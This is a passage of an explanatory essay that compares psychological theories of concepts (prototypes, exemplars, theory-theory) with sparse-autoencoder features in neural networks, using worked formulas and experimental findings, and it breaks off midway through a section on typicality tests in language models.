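# Prototype, exemplar and theory-theory accounts of concepts applied to neural network features

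## Three theories of concepts and what a network feature is

A concept is what a person uses to think about a kind of thing. Someone who judges that a sparrow is a bird, and later wonders whether birds feel the cold, uses the concept of a bird both times. Most psychologists and many philosophers treat concepts as mental representations, which are physical items in the mind or brain that refer to things in the world and recombine freely in thought. Since the 1970s they have argued about what sort of information comes with such a representation. For the concept of a bird, prototype theorists say this information is a summary of what birds are typically like. Exemplar theorists say it is a set of memories of particular birds, and theory-theorists say it is a small body of causal and explanatory knowledge about birds.

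The argument about concepts now extends to artificial neural networks. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes gradually. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, find patterns of internal activity that respond to recognisable kinds of input, such as birds or bridges. They call these patterns features and often, more loosely, concepts. Whether features are concepts, and which of the psychologists' accounts would then apply, depends on what each account implies.

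### Definitions and the trouble with typicality

According to the classical theory, which has roots in Plato, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every member of a category meets and nothing else does. On this view, people sort a new item by checking it against each condition. For example, they might decide whether someone is a bachelor by asking whether that person is adult, male and unmarried.

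Good definitions proved hard to find even for words like "game", but it was evidence about typicality that turned psychologists away from them. People rate some fruits as better examples than others, which they shouldn't if being a fruit means meeting every condition on a list, since all fruits meet those conditions equally. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, reproduce early ratings in which apples scored 1.3, plums 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2, on a scale where 1 is best. A defender of definitions could reply, for example, that atypical members take longer to sort because they have more properties to check. But then people should also be slower to deny that a chicken is a fish than to deny that a robin is one, and Laurence and Margolis report that they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) makes the milder criticism that the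 classical theory is consistent with typicality effects but doesn't explain them.

### Prototypes

The standard measurements of typicality come from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Rosch had 209 students rate 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, among them fruit, bird, vehicle and furniture. The scale ran from 1, for a very good example of the student's idea of the category, to 7, for an item that fitted very poorly or did not belong at all. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which breed one likes. The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at .97 or better. In nine of the ten categories, 95 percent of the students gave the top-ranked item a 1.

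In an experiment Rosch published in 1973, typicality ratings predicted how long people took to judge sentences such as "a robin is a bird" true or false. Rosch wrote in *Principles of Categorization* (1978) that, for everyday categories, people invariably respond "true" faster when the member is more typical. People also name typical members first when they list a category's members, and children learn them earlier.

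To find out why some members of a category are more typical than others, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked people to list the members' properties and compared the lists with typicality ratings. The most typical members shared the most properties with the rest of their category and the fewest with rival categories. Laurence and Margolis borrow an illustration that uses six properties: flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees, and eats insects. A robin has all six, while a chicken has only one.

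Prototype theorists infer from these findings that people store a summary of the properties that members of a category tend to have. In the summary for birds, some properties have more weight than others, and none is required. A new animal counts as a bird if it matches the summary well enough, so an ostrich counts even though it can't fly. If the theory is right, people's speed and accuracy in sorting items should fall gradually as the items differ more from the summary. An average-looking bird that a person has never seen should be easy to sort, and it should make no difference which particular birds went into the average.

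Rosch's 1978 chapter calls "the prototype" of an everyday category a convenient fiction, shorthand for people's judgements of how typical each member is. The findings limit which theories of representation are plausible but do not establish any one of them, and Rosch notes that storing individual examples could produce the same judgements. The same caution applies to networks. If a feature's activity rises and falls with human typicality ratings, at least two rival theories can explain the pattern.

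### Exemplars

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that a learner classifies new items using only remembered examples, each stored with its category label. The learner may also have summaries of the categories, but they play no part in the judgement. A new item calls up the stored items that resemble it, and the larger a category's share of the total resemblance, the more likely the learner is to put the item in that category.

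Medin and Schaffer multiply similarities across dimensions instead of adding them, so a single large difference can outweigh many similarities. Their example is a mannequin, which looks like a human being in most respects, but nobody mistakes it for one. The same rule means that one very close match counts for more than two moderate ones.

Their second experiment tested this theory against prototype theory. Thirty-two volunteers learned to sort nine cards into categories A and B by guessing and hearing whether they were right. The cards showed geometric shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. Suppose the prototype of category A is two large red triangles (the actual assignment varied from person to person). Card 4, an A card, shows one large red triangle, so it differs from the prototype only in number. Card 7, also an A card, shows one large red circle, so it differs in number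 and form. Under prototype theory, card 4 should be easier to learn.

An exemplar theorist compares each card with its neighbours, the cards that differ from it in just one respect. Card 4 has one neighbour in category A and two in category B, a small red triangle and a large green one. Card 7 has two neighbours in A and none in B. So card 7 should be easier, and people did make significantly fewer errors on it during learning.

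The other results were less one-sided. Medin and Schaffer compared their model with a broad class of models that add up evidence from separate dimensions, including prototype models. Their model's ranking of the nine cards by difficulty had a correlation of .99 with the observed ranking, against .81 for the additive models. But when people then sorted old and new cards without feedback, the two kinds of model did about equally well, at .81 and .79. A repeat with schematic faces found the advantage of item 7 again, but reliably only among the 14 people out of 32 who mastered the task, all of whom answered faster to face 7 than to face 4. These categories also had only four or five members each and were poorly separated, conditions under which memorising the items is a sensible way to learn.

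Perhaps the more lasting contribution was to show that stored exemplars can also explain findings that had looked like proof of prototypes. People often sort a prototype they have never seen about as accurately as the items they trained on. Stored exemplars can produce this result because the prototype is similar to many members of its own category and to few outsiders. People also lose accuracy on trained items faster than on new ones, which seemed to show that memory for a summary lasts longer than memory for the details. Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as a blurring that makes stored items more alike. In their worked example, blurring lowers accuracy from 91 to 63 percent on a trained item, but only from 91 to 69 percent on a new one. Stored exemplars may also explain typicality ratings. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores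 the idea that a typical item is one with a high total similarity to the stored members.

Exemplar theories still differ from prototype theories in one way: they imply that two items equally far from the prototype can differ in how hard they are to categorise, depending on how many stored items lie close to each.

### Theories

Prototype and exemplar theories both hold that people categorize things by similarity. In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* that similarity alone is not enough. Any two things have countless properties in common: a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 1,000 kilos, less than 1,001 kilos, and so on. Murphy and Medin proposed that people's background theories determine which properties count, and how much, before any comparison can be made. In one of their examples, a party guest jumps into a swimming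 pool fully clothed. Onlookers may well conclude that the guest is drunk because that explains the behaviour, even though few people would list jumping into pools as a typical property of drunk people.

Theory-theorists add relations between properties to what a concept stores. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of flu. People know that someone with flu has a virus and a runny nose, and they also know that the virus causes the runny nose. A list of properties would leave out that causal link. On this view, people categorize a new item by asking which category best explains what they know about it, including its origin and what is inside it. The word "theory" can overstate this knowledge, which may be only a few loosely connected beliefs.

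The best-known evidence comes from Frank Keil's transformation studies, published in 1989. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a filmed demonstration of the method, retells a story in which a raccoon is changed step by step until it looks just like a skunk, black with a white stripe, and smells like one because of implanted glands. The experimenter then asks the child which animal it is. In a companion story, a tire is turned into a shoe. JoVE's protocol calls for children aged five, seven and nine, and the answers change with age. The youngest often accept that the animal is now a skunk. Older children, like adults, mostly insist that it is still a raccoon, but readily accept that the tire has become a shoe.

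Anyone who sorts by visible properties should say that the raccoon has become a skunk, because by the end of the story it matches the skunk prototype and resembles every skunk the child can remember. A similarity theorist can reply that parentage and internal organs are also properties, and that they carry a lot of weight. This is fair, but it brings back Murphy and Medin's question of where the weights come from and why they differ between animals and shoes. A nine-year-old need only assume that something inside a raccoon makes it a raccoon and causes it to look the way raccoons normally do, so the studies do not show that children of that age have a detailed theory of biology.

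The theory-theory therefore predicts that quick and considered judgements will differ. Similarity explains people's judgements well when they answer quickly and without reflection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but fails when they stop to think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, theory-theorists also objected that prototypes form by statistical association and adjust passively to new stimuli, with little room for active revision. Neural networks, too, learn by statistical adjustment, but whether they therefore learn prototypes and little else needs testing, because the learning method alone doesn't establish it.

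### Hidden states, features and sparse autoencoders

A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, processes text as tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers, the network has a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer uses its weights to compute new hidden states from the previous ones, and the model uses the last layer's hidden states to compute the probability of each possible next token. Networks that process images have hidden states too, for a whole image or for patches of it.

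One can picture a hidden state as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each of its numbers. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among those numbers, and a hidden state may point along it strongly, weakly, or not at all. A feature is a direction, or a unit trained to detect one, that responds to a recognisable kind of input. Its activation is a single number that measures how strongly it responds.

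A bird feature might have an activation of 9 on the word "robin" in a sentence about a garden, 5 on "penguin", and 0 on "bridge". These numbers are invented, and whether real activations follow this order would need to be tested experimentally.

The individual numbers in a hidden state seldom make good features by themselves. One of them may rise for birds, for legal citations and for Korean text alike, probably because the network has more kinds of thing to represent than it has numbers and so overlays them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the hidden states of the first, and it works in two steps:

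1. Each of its units, of which there may be tens of thousands or even millions, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The weights in this sum are the unit's input weights. If the sum is too low, the unit's activation is zero.
2. Each active unit contributes a fixed direction of its own, in proportion to its activation. The sum of these contributions is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state.

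Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises the use of many units at once, so only a few units in the large set are active on any one token. "Sparse" refers to this small number of active units.

Training does not label a unit "birds." Researchers add that label after looking through the texts on which the unit is most active and noticing that they concern birds. The label is a hypothesis based largely on the texts that activate the unit most strongly. Researchers can test it by steering, which means setting the activation by hand and observing how the model's output changes.

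Psychologists and interpretability researchers use "feature" differently. Psychologists use it for a component of a concept, or for the property that the component expresses. Laurence and Margolis, for example, call FLIES and LAYS EGGS features of BIRD. An interpretability researcher's bird feature is a candidate for representing the whole category, and the same network may well have a separate feature for wings. From here on, "feature" always has the network sense, and "property" replaces the psychologists' term.

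### Concept and conception

The word "concept" also has two meanings. The concept of a bird can be the representation that refers to birds and is used in thoughts about them, or the body of information that a thinker uses to sort birds and draw conclusions about them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" for the representation and "conception", a term from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, for the body of information. In this usage, prototypes, exemplars and intuitive theories are all kinds of conception. One representation can give access to all three, and many researchers now think that it does in people.

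The distinction matters because a conception can be badly wrong while the concept still refers to the right thing. People once believed that evil spirits or divine punishment caused smallpox. Laurence and Margolis argue that these people could be mistaken about smallpox only if their concept referred to the same disease that doctors have in mind today. Something other than stored beliefs must then fix the reference. Most philosophical theories explain reference by a relation between the representation and the world. A representation might refer to birds because it carries information about them in some privileged way, or because acting on birds stabilised its use during learning or evolution.

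Asking which theory fits the bird feature combines two questions, what makes the feature activate and what it stands for. Suppose it also activates on bats. That response is an error if the feature stands for birds, but not if it stands for flying animals. A prototype, a set of exemplars or a theory may help explain why bats activate the feature, but none of them determines which description is correct, which requires an account of reference.

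Where the network stores its information about birds is a separate question. The feature's input weights determine which hidden states activate it, so they might contain a summary of typical birds. But earlier layers produce those hidden states, and may already have done much of the work of telling birds from bats. Weights in later layers determine what the active feature does, such as making "nest" and "feathers" more probable. Other features may also carry some of the information, since the word "robin" may activate features for animals, singing and gardens, which later layers use together.

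According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a concept may give access to a separate piece of information, such as the memory that Paris is the capital of France, or it may simply dispose the thinker to make an inference, such as from "whale" to "mammal". In a network, features that become active alongside a bird feature look more like information it gives access to, and the weights in later layers look more like dispositions, though the line between the two is unlikely to be sharp.

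Laurence and Margolis draw a related contrast between two models of a concept's structure. On the containment model, a concept has other concepts as literal parts, so nobody can think DROPPED THE ACCORDION without thinking ACCORDION. On the inferential model, a concept is only linked to other concepts, so a person can think RED without thinking COLOUR, as long as they are disposed to infer one from the other. A feature's activation is a single number with no parts, so it cannot contain "has wings" as the containment model requires. The feature's direction has more structure and may overlap with the direction for animals, but overlap is much weaker than having a part, so the inferential model seems to fit better.

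The question of whether a bird feature "is a prototype" may therefore be about its input weights alone or about everything in the network that bears on birds, and the answers can differ. A researcher could give a language model a story like Keil's, in which surgeons alter a robin until it looks like a bat. The bird feature might stop activating towards the end, where the words describe a bat, while the model might still answer that the animal is a robin, based on earlier sentences and weights elsewhere in the network. The feature's inactivity would be evidence about what activates it, but would not settle whether the network holds the causal knowledge that Keil's older children seem to have.

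## What a feature computes, compared with prototype and exemplar models

A one-line formula computes a bird feature's activation from a hidden state. The standard prototype and exemplar models of how people categorize things are also one-line formulas. Each formula takes a list of numbers describing an item and returns a single number, so one can give all of them the same items and see where their outputs differ.

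### Three formulas

In the simplest kind of sparse autoencoder, a feature's activation is

activation = ReLU(w·x + b)

The hidden state is x, and w is the feature's list of input weights, one for each number in x. The dot product w·x is the weighted sum described earlier, which multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The bias, b, is a constant. If b is negative, the weighted sum must exceed −b before the feature becomes active. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

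A standard prototype model computes

similarity = exp(−c·d(x, p))

Here x describes the item, p is the prototype, and d(x, p) is the distance between them. The prototype is usually the average of the category's members. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Similarity is 1 when the item matches the prototype exactly, and it shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The sensitivity, c, sets how fast it shrinks. With c = 1, an item one unit away has a similarity of 0.37, and an item two units away has a similarity of 0.14.

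The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model into the generalized context model, or GCM. It applies the same function to every stored example e of a category and adds up the results:

total similarity = Σ exp(−c·d(x, e))

A choice rule then converts the totals into a probability:

probability of choosing category A = total similarity to A ÷ total similarity to all categories

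Examples the learner has met more often carry more weight in these sums. Wills's *Models of Categorization* describes a further refinement, in which attention stretches some dimensions of the space and compresses others so that the categories are easier to separate.

The model's definition of distance depends on whether people can easily attend to the dimensions separately. When they can't, as with hue and saturation, modellers normally use straight-line distance. When they can, modellers use city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension. Adding distances inside exp is the same as multiplying similarities, since exp(−(d₁ + d₂)) = exp(−d₁) × exp(−d₂). This is the multiplication rule that keeps Medin and Schaffer's mannequin from counting as a person. In a feature's weighted sum, by contrast, a high enough value on one dimension can make up for a severe mismatch on another.

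Total similarity and the choice rule can rank items differently, and people's judgements can reflect both rankings. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* reanalyses an experiment in which people learned a category of shapes defined by two critical properties. Shapes with exactly one of the properties always belonged to the category. In one condition, shapes with both belonged 75 percent of the time. People judged the shapes with both to be the better examples in 71 percent of comparisons, but by the end of training they put those shapes in the category 79 percent of the time, against nearly 100 percent for shapes with one. On the exemplar account, people had seen many category members with both properties, which raised the total similarity, but had also seen shapes with both properties given the opposite label, which lowered the ratio in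 the choice rule.

A ReLU feature is more like the total than the ratio, because its activation depends on the input and its own weights, not on the other features.

### When a dot product measures closeness

Suppose a feature's weights equal the prototype, so that w = p. Whether its activation then measures closeness to the prototype depends on the lengths of the inputs. Write ‖x‖ for the length of x, meaning its distance from the origin, the point where every number is zero. The squared straight-line distance between x and p expands to

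‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·p + ‖p‖²

The last term is the same for every input. If all inputs have the same length, the first term is also constant, so the distance depends only on the dot product and shrinks as the dot product grows. The feature then ranks inputs in the same order as the prototype model, except that inputs below its threshold all tie at zero.

When lengths differ, the ranking can change, because greater length alone can raise an input's dot product with p. Many language models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before passing it to the next layer, but an autoencoder applied before that rescaling receives inputs of many lengths.

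### A worked example

Take a category with four members in a two-dimensional space: (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2). Their average is p = (2, 1.5). Set w = p, b = −3 and c = 1, and use straight-line distance. The three formulas give:

| Input | Feature activation | Prototype similarity | Total similarity to the four members |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.72 |
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0.61 | 1.98 |
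| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.61 | 1.98 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 0.33 | 1.72 |
| p = (2, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 | 1.87 |
| 2p = (4, 3) | 9.5 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The members (1, 1) and (3, 2) lie on opposite sides of the average and equally far from it, so they score the same under both psychological models. The feature is twelve times as active on (3, 2). Doubling the average to (4, 3) gives an input well outside the category. Prototype similarity falls from 1 to 0.08 and the exemplar total from 1.87 to 0.44, while the feature's activation nearly triples. Changing the bias would not remove these differences, since it shifts every weighted sum by the same amount.

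The two psychological models also disagree with each other, though less sharply. The exemplar total is higher at (2, 1) than at the average, because a stored item has a similarity of 1 to itself. The same pattern appears in another experiment that *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* reanalyses, in which people learned which of two clubs various fictional characters belonged to. They classified each club's average member most confidently, although they had never seen that member. But they were more confident of having seen some of the frequently presented members than of having seen the average one. A learner who had stored only the average should have recognised the average best. An exemplar model with one adjustable parameter reproduced the orderings for both classification and recognition, with rank correlations of .95 and .94 respectively.

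### Extremes, ideals and caricatures

A response that keeps growing beyond the average makes more sense as a way of telling two categories apart. Suppose a rival category has the average q. Subtracting an input's squared distance to p from its squared distance to q gives

‖x − q‖² − ‖x − p‖² = 2(p − q)·x + ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

The ‖x‖² terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum plus a constant. A ReLU feature with weights 2(p − q) and bias ‖q‖² − ‖p‖² is therefore active exactly when the input is closer to p than to q, so it divides inputs into the same two groups as a model with two prototypes. However, its activation strength measures how much closer the input is to p than to q in squared distance, which keeps growing as the input moves past p and away from q. The feature in the worked example nearly makes this comparison. If its bias were −3.125, its activation would be half the difference between the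 input's squared distances to the origin and to p.

Decision-bound models in psychology behave this way. The learner draws a boundary through the space, and an item is easier to categorise the further it lies from that boundary, even if it resembles no known member. A feature's boundary lies where w·x + b = 0, and its activation is proportional to how far the input lies beyond that boundary. As Wills notes, people extrapolate this way in some experiments, and some of those results are hard to explain without a boundary.

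How typical an item seems can depend on its similarity to an ideal as well as to the category's average. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985), compared ordinary categories, such as birds, with categories formed to serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. The ideal diet food has no calories, although few foods come close to that. For the goal-based categories, similarity to the ideal predicted how good an example people judged an item to be, but similarity to the average did not. For the ordinary categories, both did. After a second experiment, Barsalou concluded that averages and ideals both causally affect these judgements, and that which of them matters for a given category can change with context.

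A caricature exaggerates whatever distinguishes a category from its rivals, which is the direction in which p − q points. Goldstone, Steyvers and Rogosky, in *Conceptual interrelatedness and caricatures*, call concepts interrelated to the extent that each affects how people characterise the others, and isolated to the extent that it does not. A feature with weights p − q is closer to an interrelated concept, because its weights depend on the rival category as well as its own.

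If a bird feature responded most strongly to an exaggerated bird, that would be evidence that it doesn't measure similarity to the average bird. But it would not show that the feature is unlike human concepts, because people also sometimes judge things by how close they are to an ideal.

### A category in two clusters

Prototype and exemplar models disagree more sharply about categories whose members fall into separate groups. Spoons, for example, tend to be either small and metal or large and wooden. If the first coordinate is size and the second is how metallic the spoon is, a small metal spoon could be at (0, 3) and a large wooden one at (3, 0). Their average is (1.5, 1.5), a medium-sized, half-metal spoon unlike either of them.

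With c = 1, the prototype model gives this midpoint a similarity of 1 and each real spoon 0.12. The exemplar model reverses the order, giving the midpoint a total similarity of 0.24 and each spoon 1.01. A feature with w = p and b = −3 has an activation of 1.5 on all three.

Changing the weights would not make the feature match either model, because the value of w·x + b halfway between two points is always the average of its values at those points. If a feature is active on both clusters, its activation at the midpoint is therefore the average of the other two. It can't peak there, as prototype similarity does, or fall below both, as the exemplar total does.

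Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the inputs that activate a ReLU feature fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A feature that covers two points therefore also covers the whole line between them. If another utensil lies between two clusters of spoons, no single ReLU feature can pick out all the spoons and nothing else. A group of features that must all be active together cannot do so either, because the overlap of several half-spaces also contains the line between any two of its points. A network could still use one feature for each cluster and let later layers treat either as a sign of a spoon. That would be a step towards the exemplar model, with two stored patterns where the prototype theorist expects one.

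Whether the psychological models give different results depends on their similarity function, though. Some modellers use a Gaussian function, exp(−c·d²), which falls slowly at first and then steeply. With c = 1, the real spoons still score well above the midpoint. With c = 0.05, the exemplar total is 1.60 at the midpoint and 1.41 at each spoon, so an exemplar model with broad Gaussian similarity rates the midpoint highest, as the prototype model does.

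### How the type of autoencoder shapes the response

The half-space follows from the ReLU formula, and researchers also use autoencoders with other formulas. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each type of autoencoder is built on an assumption about how categories are arranged, and tends to miss categories arranged differently.

JumpReLU autoencoders make the smallest change. They use the score w·x + b as the activation if it exceeds a threshold, and set the activation to zero otherwise. The activation jumps from zero to the threshold value, whereas an ordinary ReLU rises continuously from zero, but the active region is still a half-space.

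A TopK autoencoder computes the scores of all its features and keeps only the k highest, where the researcher chooses k. Zhang and colleagues call this relative activation, because a feature's activity depends on its competitors, as a category's probability does under the GCM's choice rule. Moving the input from p to 2p still raises the score of the feature in the worked example, but if enough other scores overtake it, the feature drops out of the top k and its activation falls to zero. The region where a feature is active consists of wedges that spread out from the origin, which suits categories that lie in different directions. A fixed k works poorly when some categories have more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues built five artificial clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK autoencoders captured 80 percent of a cluster's variation only when k exceeded its number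 of dimensions.

The same researchers designed an encoder based on distance, called SpaDE (for Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each of its units stores a point, which they call a prototype, and the unit's score is

score = −λ·‖x − wᵢ‖²

where wᵢ is the unit's stored point and λ plays much the same role as c. A function called sparsemax then subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the remaining activations add up to 1.

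The requirement that activations add up to 1 makes this model behave more like a choice rule than the prototype model it resembles. Suppose λ = 1 and there are only two units, one with its stored point at p from the worked example and the other at the origin. The unit at p has an activation of 1 when the input is p, and also when the input is 2p, because 2p is much nearer to p than to the origin. If a third unit has its stored point at 2p, the activation of the unit at p drops to zero for that input. A high activation means that a unit's point is nearer to the input than the other units' points are, though all of the points may be far away.

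Hindupur and colleagues compared the encoders by training them on artificial clusters in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. They scored each unit from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the unit was active on every point of a cluster and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never above 0.5 on one that a line could not. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In a test on DINOv2, a vision network, SpaDE also had the most selective units for all ten classes of photographs, with perfect scores for a few, including the English springer (a breed of dog) and the French horn.

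These tests used mutually exclusive categories, and the artificial ones were compact clusters, which suit an encoder based on distance. The results still matter for matching features to psychological theories. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) warns that autoencoders' usual scores, for accurate reconstruction and sparse activity, are not enough to show how well they pick out concepts. If SpaDE units respond only near particular points, that is partly because SpaDE's formula uses distances. A ReLU feature's growing response to extremes likewise comes partly from the ReLU formula. Neither finding would be much evidence about the network until a researcher had checked it with a different encoder.

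### Typicality in deep linear networks

The weights in the worked example were chosen by hand. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out what weights a very simple network learns through training. The network receives a pattern that identifies an item, such as a canary, and must predict the item's properties, such as being able to fly. It has two layers of weights, which compute only weighted sums, with no ReLU. Its learning process can be solved exactly, at least when the weights start very small and the input patterns for different items are uncorrelated.

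The network learns a set of axes, each capturing one distinction, such as birds versus fish. The axes come from singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of items and properties into simple patterns. Each pattern gives every item a position, v, gives every property a weight, u, and has an overall strength, s. The network learns stronger patterns faster, so it separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

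Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for a distinction as its position on the axis. The most typical birds are those at one extreme, the most typical fish are at the other, and a rose is near zero. They then prove that typicality and prototypes determine each other:

v of an item = (1/(P·s)) × the sum, over properties, of u × o

u of a property = (1/(P·s)) × the sum, over items, of v × o

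P is the number of training examples, and o indicates whether the item has the property. In the top line, an item's typicality is a scaled dot product between its properties and the list of weights u. In the bottom line, u is a sum of all the items weighted by their typicality, so Saxe and colleagues call it the category's prototype.

For example, suppose a robin flies and has feathers, a penguin has feathers and swims, and a trout swims and has gills. One axis a network would learn from these facts has a prototype with +0.5 for flying, +0.5 for feathers, −0.5 for swimming and −0.5 for gills. On this axis, the robin's typicality is 0.71, the penguin's is 0 and the trout's is −0.71.

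The learned prototype is in effect the robin minus the trout, so swimming counts against an item. An ordinary average of the robin and the penguin would include some swimming, because penguins swim. The prototype is a contrast between categories, much closer to a caricature than to an average. An imaginary animal with twice the robin's values would be twice as typical as the robin.

In this network, a more typical item also produces a larger response along the axis, so any measure of performance that improves with the size of the response will be better for typical items, as people's performance is. Saxe and colleagues derive this result mathematically for a definition of typicality, without fitting human ratings, and their axes are not SAE features. But the result shows that typicality effects can arise in a network that measures no distances and stores no examples, so these effects are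 weak evidence that a larger network does either.

### From one stored point to many

Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, argue that prototype and exemplar models differ, technically, only in how many points they use to represent a category. A program that stores each category's average and picks the nearest is a pure prototype model. One that stores every training example and picks the category of the nearest is, by their account, a pure exemplar model. (The GCM adds up similarity to all the examples, but when c is very large the nearest one dominates.)

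Psychologists have built several models that fall between prototype and exemplar models. The "reduced exemplar" model, REX, merges similar examples into clusters. SUSTAIN, another clustering model, adds a cluster when it puts an item in the wrong category, so a category with many exceptions ends up with more clusters. Statisticians face a similar choice when they estimate how the members of a category are distributed. In *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) compare a prototype model to fitting one curve of a fixed shape, and an exemplar model to building up the curve from the individual data points. They also trained a network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 500 learned prototypes, an average of 50 for each digit. Rosch probably wouldn't have called 50 points a prototype, but they are far fewer than the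 roughly 6,000 images of each digit.

A single ReLU feature has one list of weights, which seems to put it at the prototype end. However, the number of stored points matters only if similarity is nonlinear, as it is in the GCM. Suppose that a learner measured similarity by the dot product and added it up over n stored examples. The total would be

Σ x·e = x·(Σ e) = n(x·p)

which is n times the dot product with the average. For the four members in the worked example, it is four times x·p, whatever the input. The learner could store all four examples or just their average, and no test of its responses would show which. A feature's weighted sum before the ReLU has exactly this form, so when w = p one can describe it equally well as a prototype or as a sum over exemplars.

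A set of features can fall anywhere on the range between prototype and exemplar models, depending partly on settings that researchers choose. An autoencoder with few units may have a single unit for birds, while a larger one may have separate units for songbirds, penguins and cartoon ducks. Hindupur and colleagues caution that SpaDE units may come to represent special cases if researchers push sparsity too far. In the limit, each unit would represent a single training item, and the set would amount to an exemplar memory.

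### What the formulas leave open

The comparisons so far have assumed a space in which similarity can be measured. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, points out that a similarity model needs a set of dimensions and a measure of distance to compare anything. Cognitive scientists choose the dimensions in advance, while a network learns its own during training, and these usually have no obvious meaning. Stretching one dimension can turn a typical member of a category into an outlier, so an item near the average in a network's space may be far from the average in the space that best describes people's judgements. Checking whether the two spaces agree requires data from people.

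The formulas also don't specify which hidden states a network actually produces, and it may never produce one like 2p. If the hidden states for birds all have nearly the same length, a feature with w = p will rank them almost exactly as a prototype model would, and its response to extremes will hardly matter in practice. Checking this requires measuring real activations. A language model can also use attention to draw on earlier examples in the text, which may produce exemplar-like behaviour that a feature's formula doesn't capture.

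The theory-theory has no agreed formula to compare with the others. Otsuka suggests a partial counterpart, drawn from the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze, in which a concept is a function that constrains how properties may combine. One such constraint is that flying animals usually have lungs and not gills. A weighted sum can't express this kind of rule over its inputs, because each input contributes the same amount whatever the others are. But earlier layers of the network can combine properties before the feature is computed. If one number in the hidden state is high only when an animal has both wings and lungs, a feature with a large weight on that number responds to the combination. The formula ReLU(w·x + b) would be the same whether the network had learned why flying animals need lungs or only that the two words often appear together.

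## Comparing network activations with human typicality ratings

Psychologists have collected typicality ratings since the 1970s, so researchers can check whether a network orders the members of a category as people do. They give the network each item as a word or picture and record the resulting hidden state. They then measure its similarity to a representation of the category, such as the hidden state for the word "bird" or the average hidden state for many birds, and compare these similarities with the ratings.

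Most of these studies use cosine similarity and Spearman's rank correlation. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores length, so the doubled average in the earlier worked example would score 1. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

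### Categories and typicality in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The typicality ratings came from two of Rosch's studies and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. For each item, the researchers took the model's input embedding, the fixed list of numbers it looks up for a token before any layer processes it. They also took the hidden states from every layer while the model read a bare sentence such as "This is a robin." When an item had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

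The researchers first tested whether the items fall into the human categories. They grouped the items with k-means, an algorithm that puts each item in the cluster with the nearest average. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories, but did not give the algorithm the categories themselves. They then measured how well the clusters matched the categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI).

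Mutual information measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its category. Even random clusters reveal a little by luck, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance:

AMI = (I − E) ÷ (H − E)

Here I is the mutual information, and E is its average value for random clusters of the same sizes. H is the information needed to specify an item's category or its cluster, whichever is larger. A perfect match scores 1, and a match no better than chance scores about 0.

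Suppose the algorithm sorts a robin, a sparrow, a chair and a table into two pairs. If it puts the birds together, you can tell an item's category from its cluster, which gives one bit of information. If it pairs the robin with the chair, the clusters give no information about category. Only one of the three possible pairings is right, so E is a third of a bit. The right pairing has an AMI of (1 − ⅓) ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1, and a wrong one has (0 − ⅓) ÷ (1 − ⅓) = −0.5.

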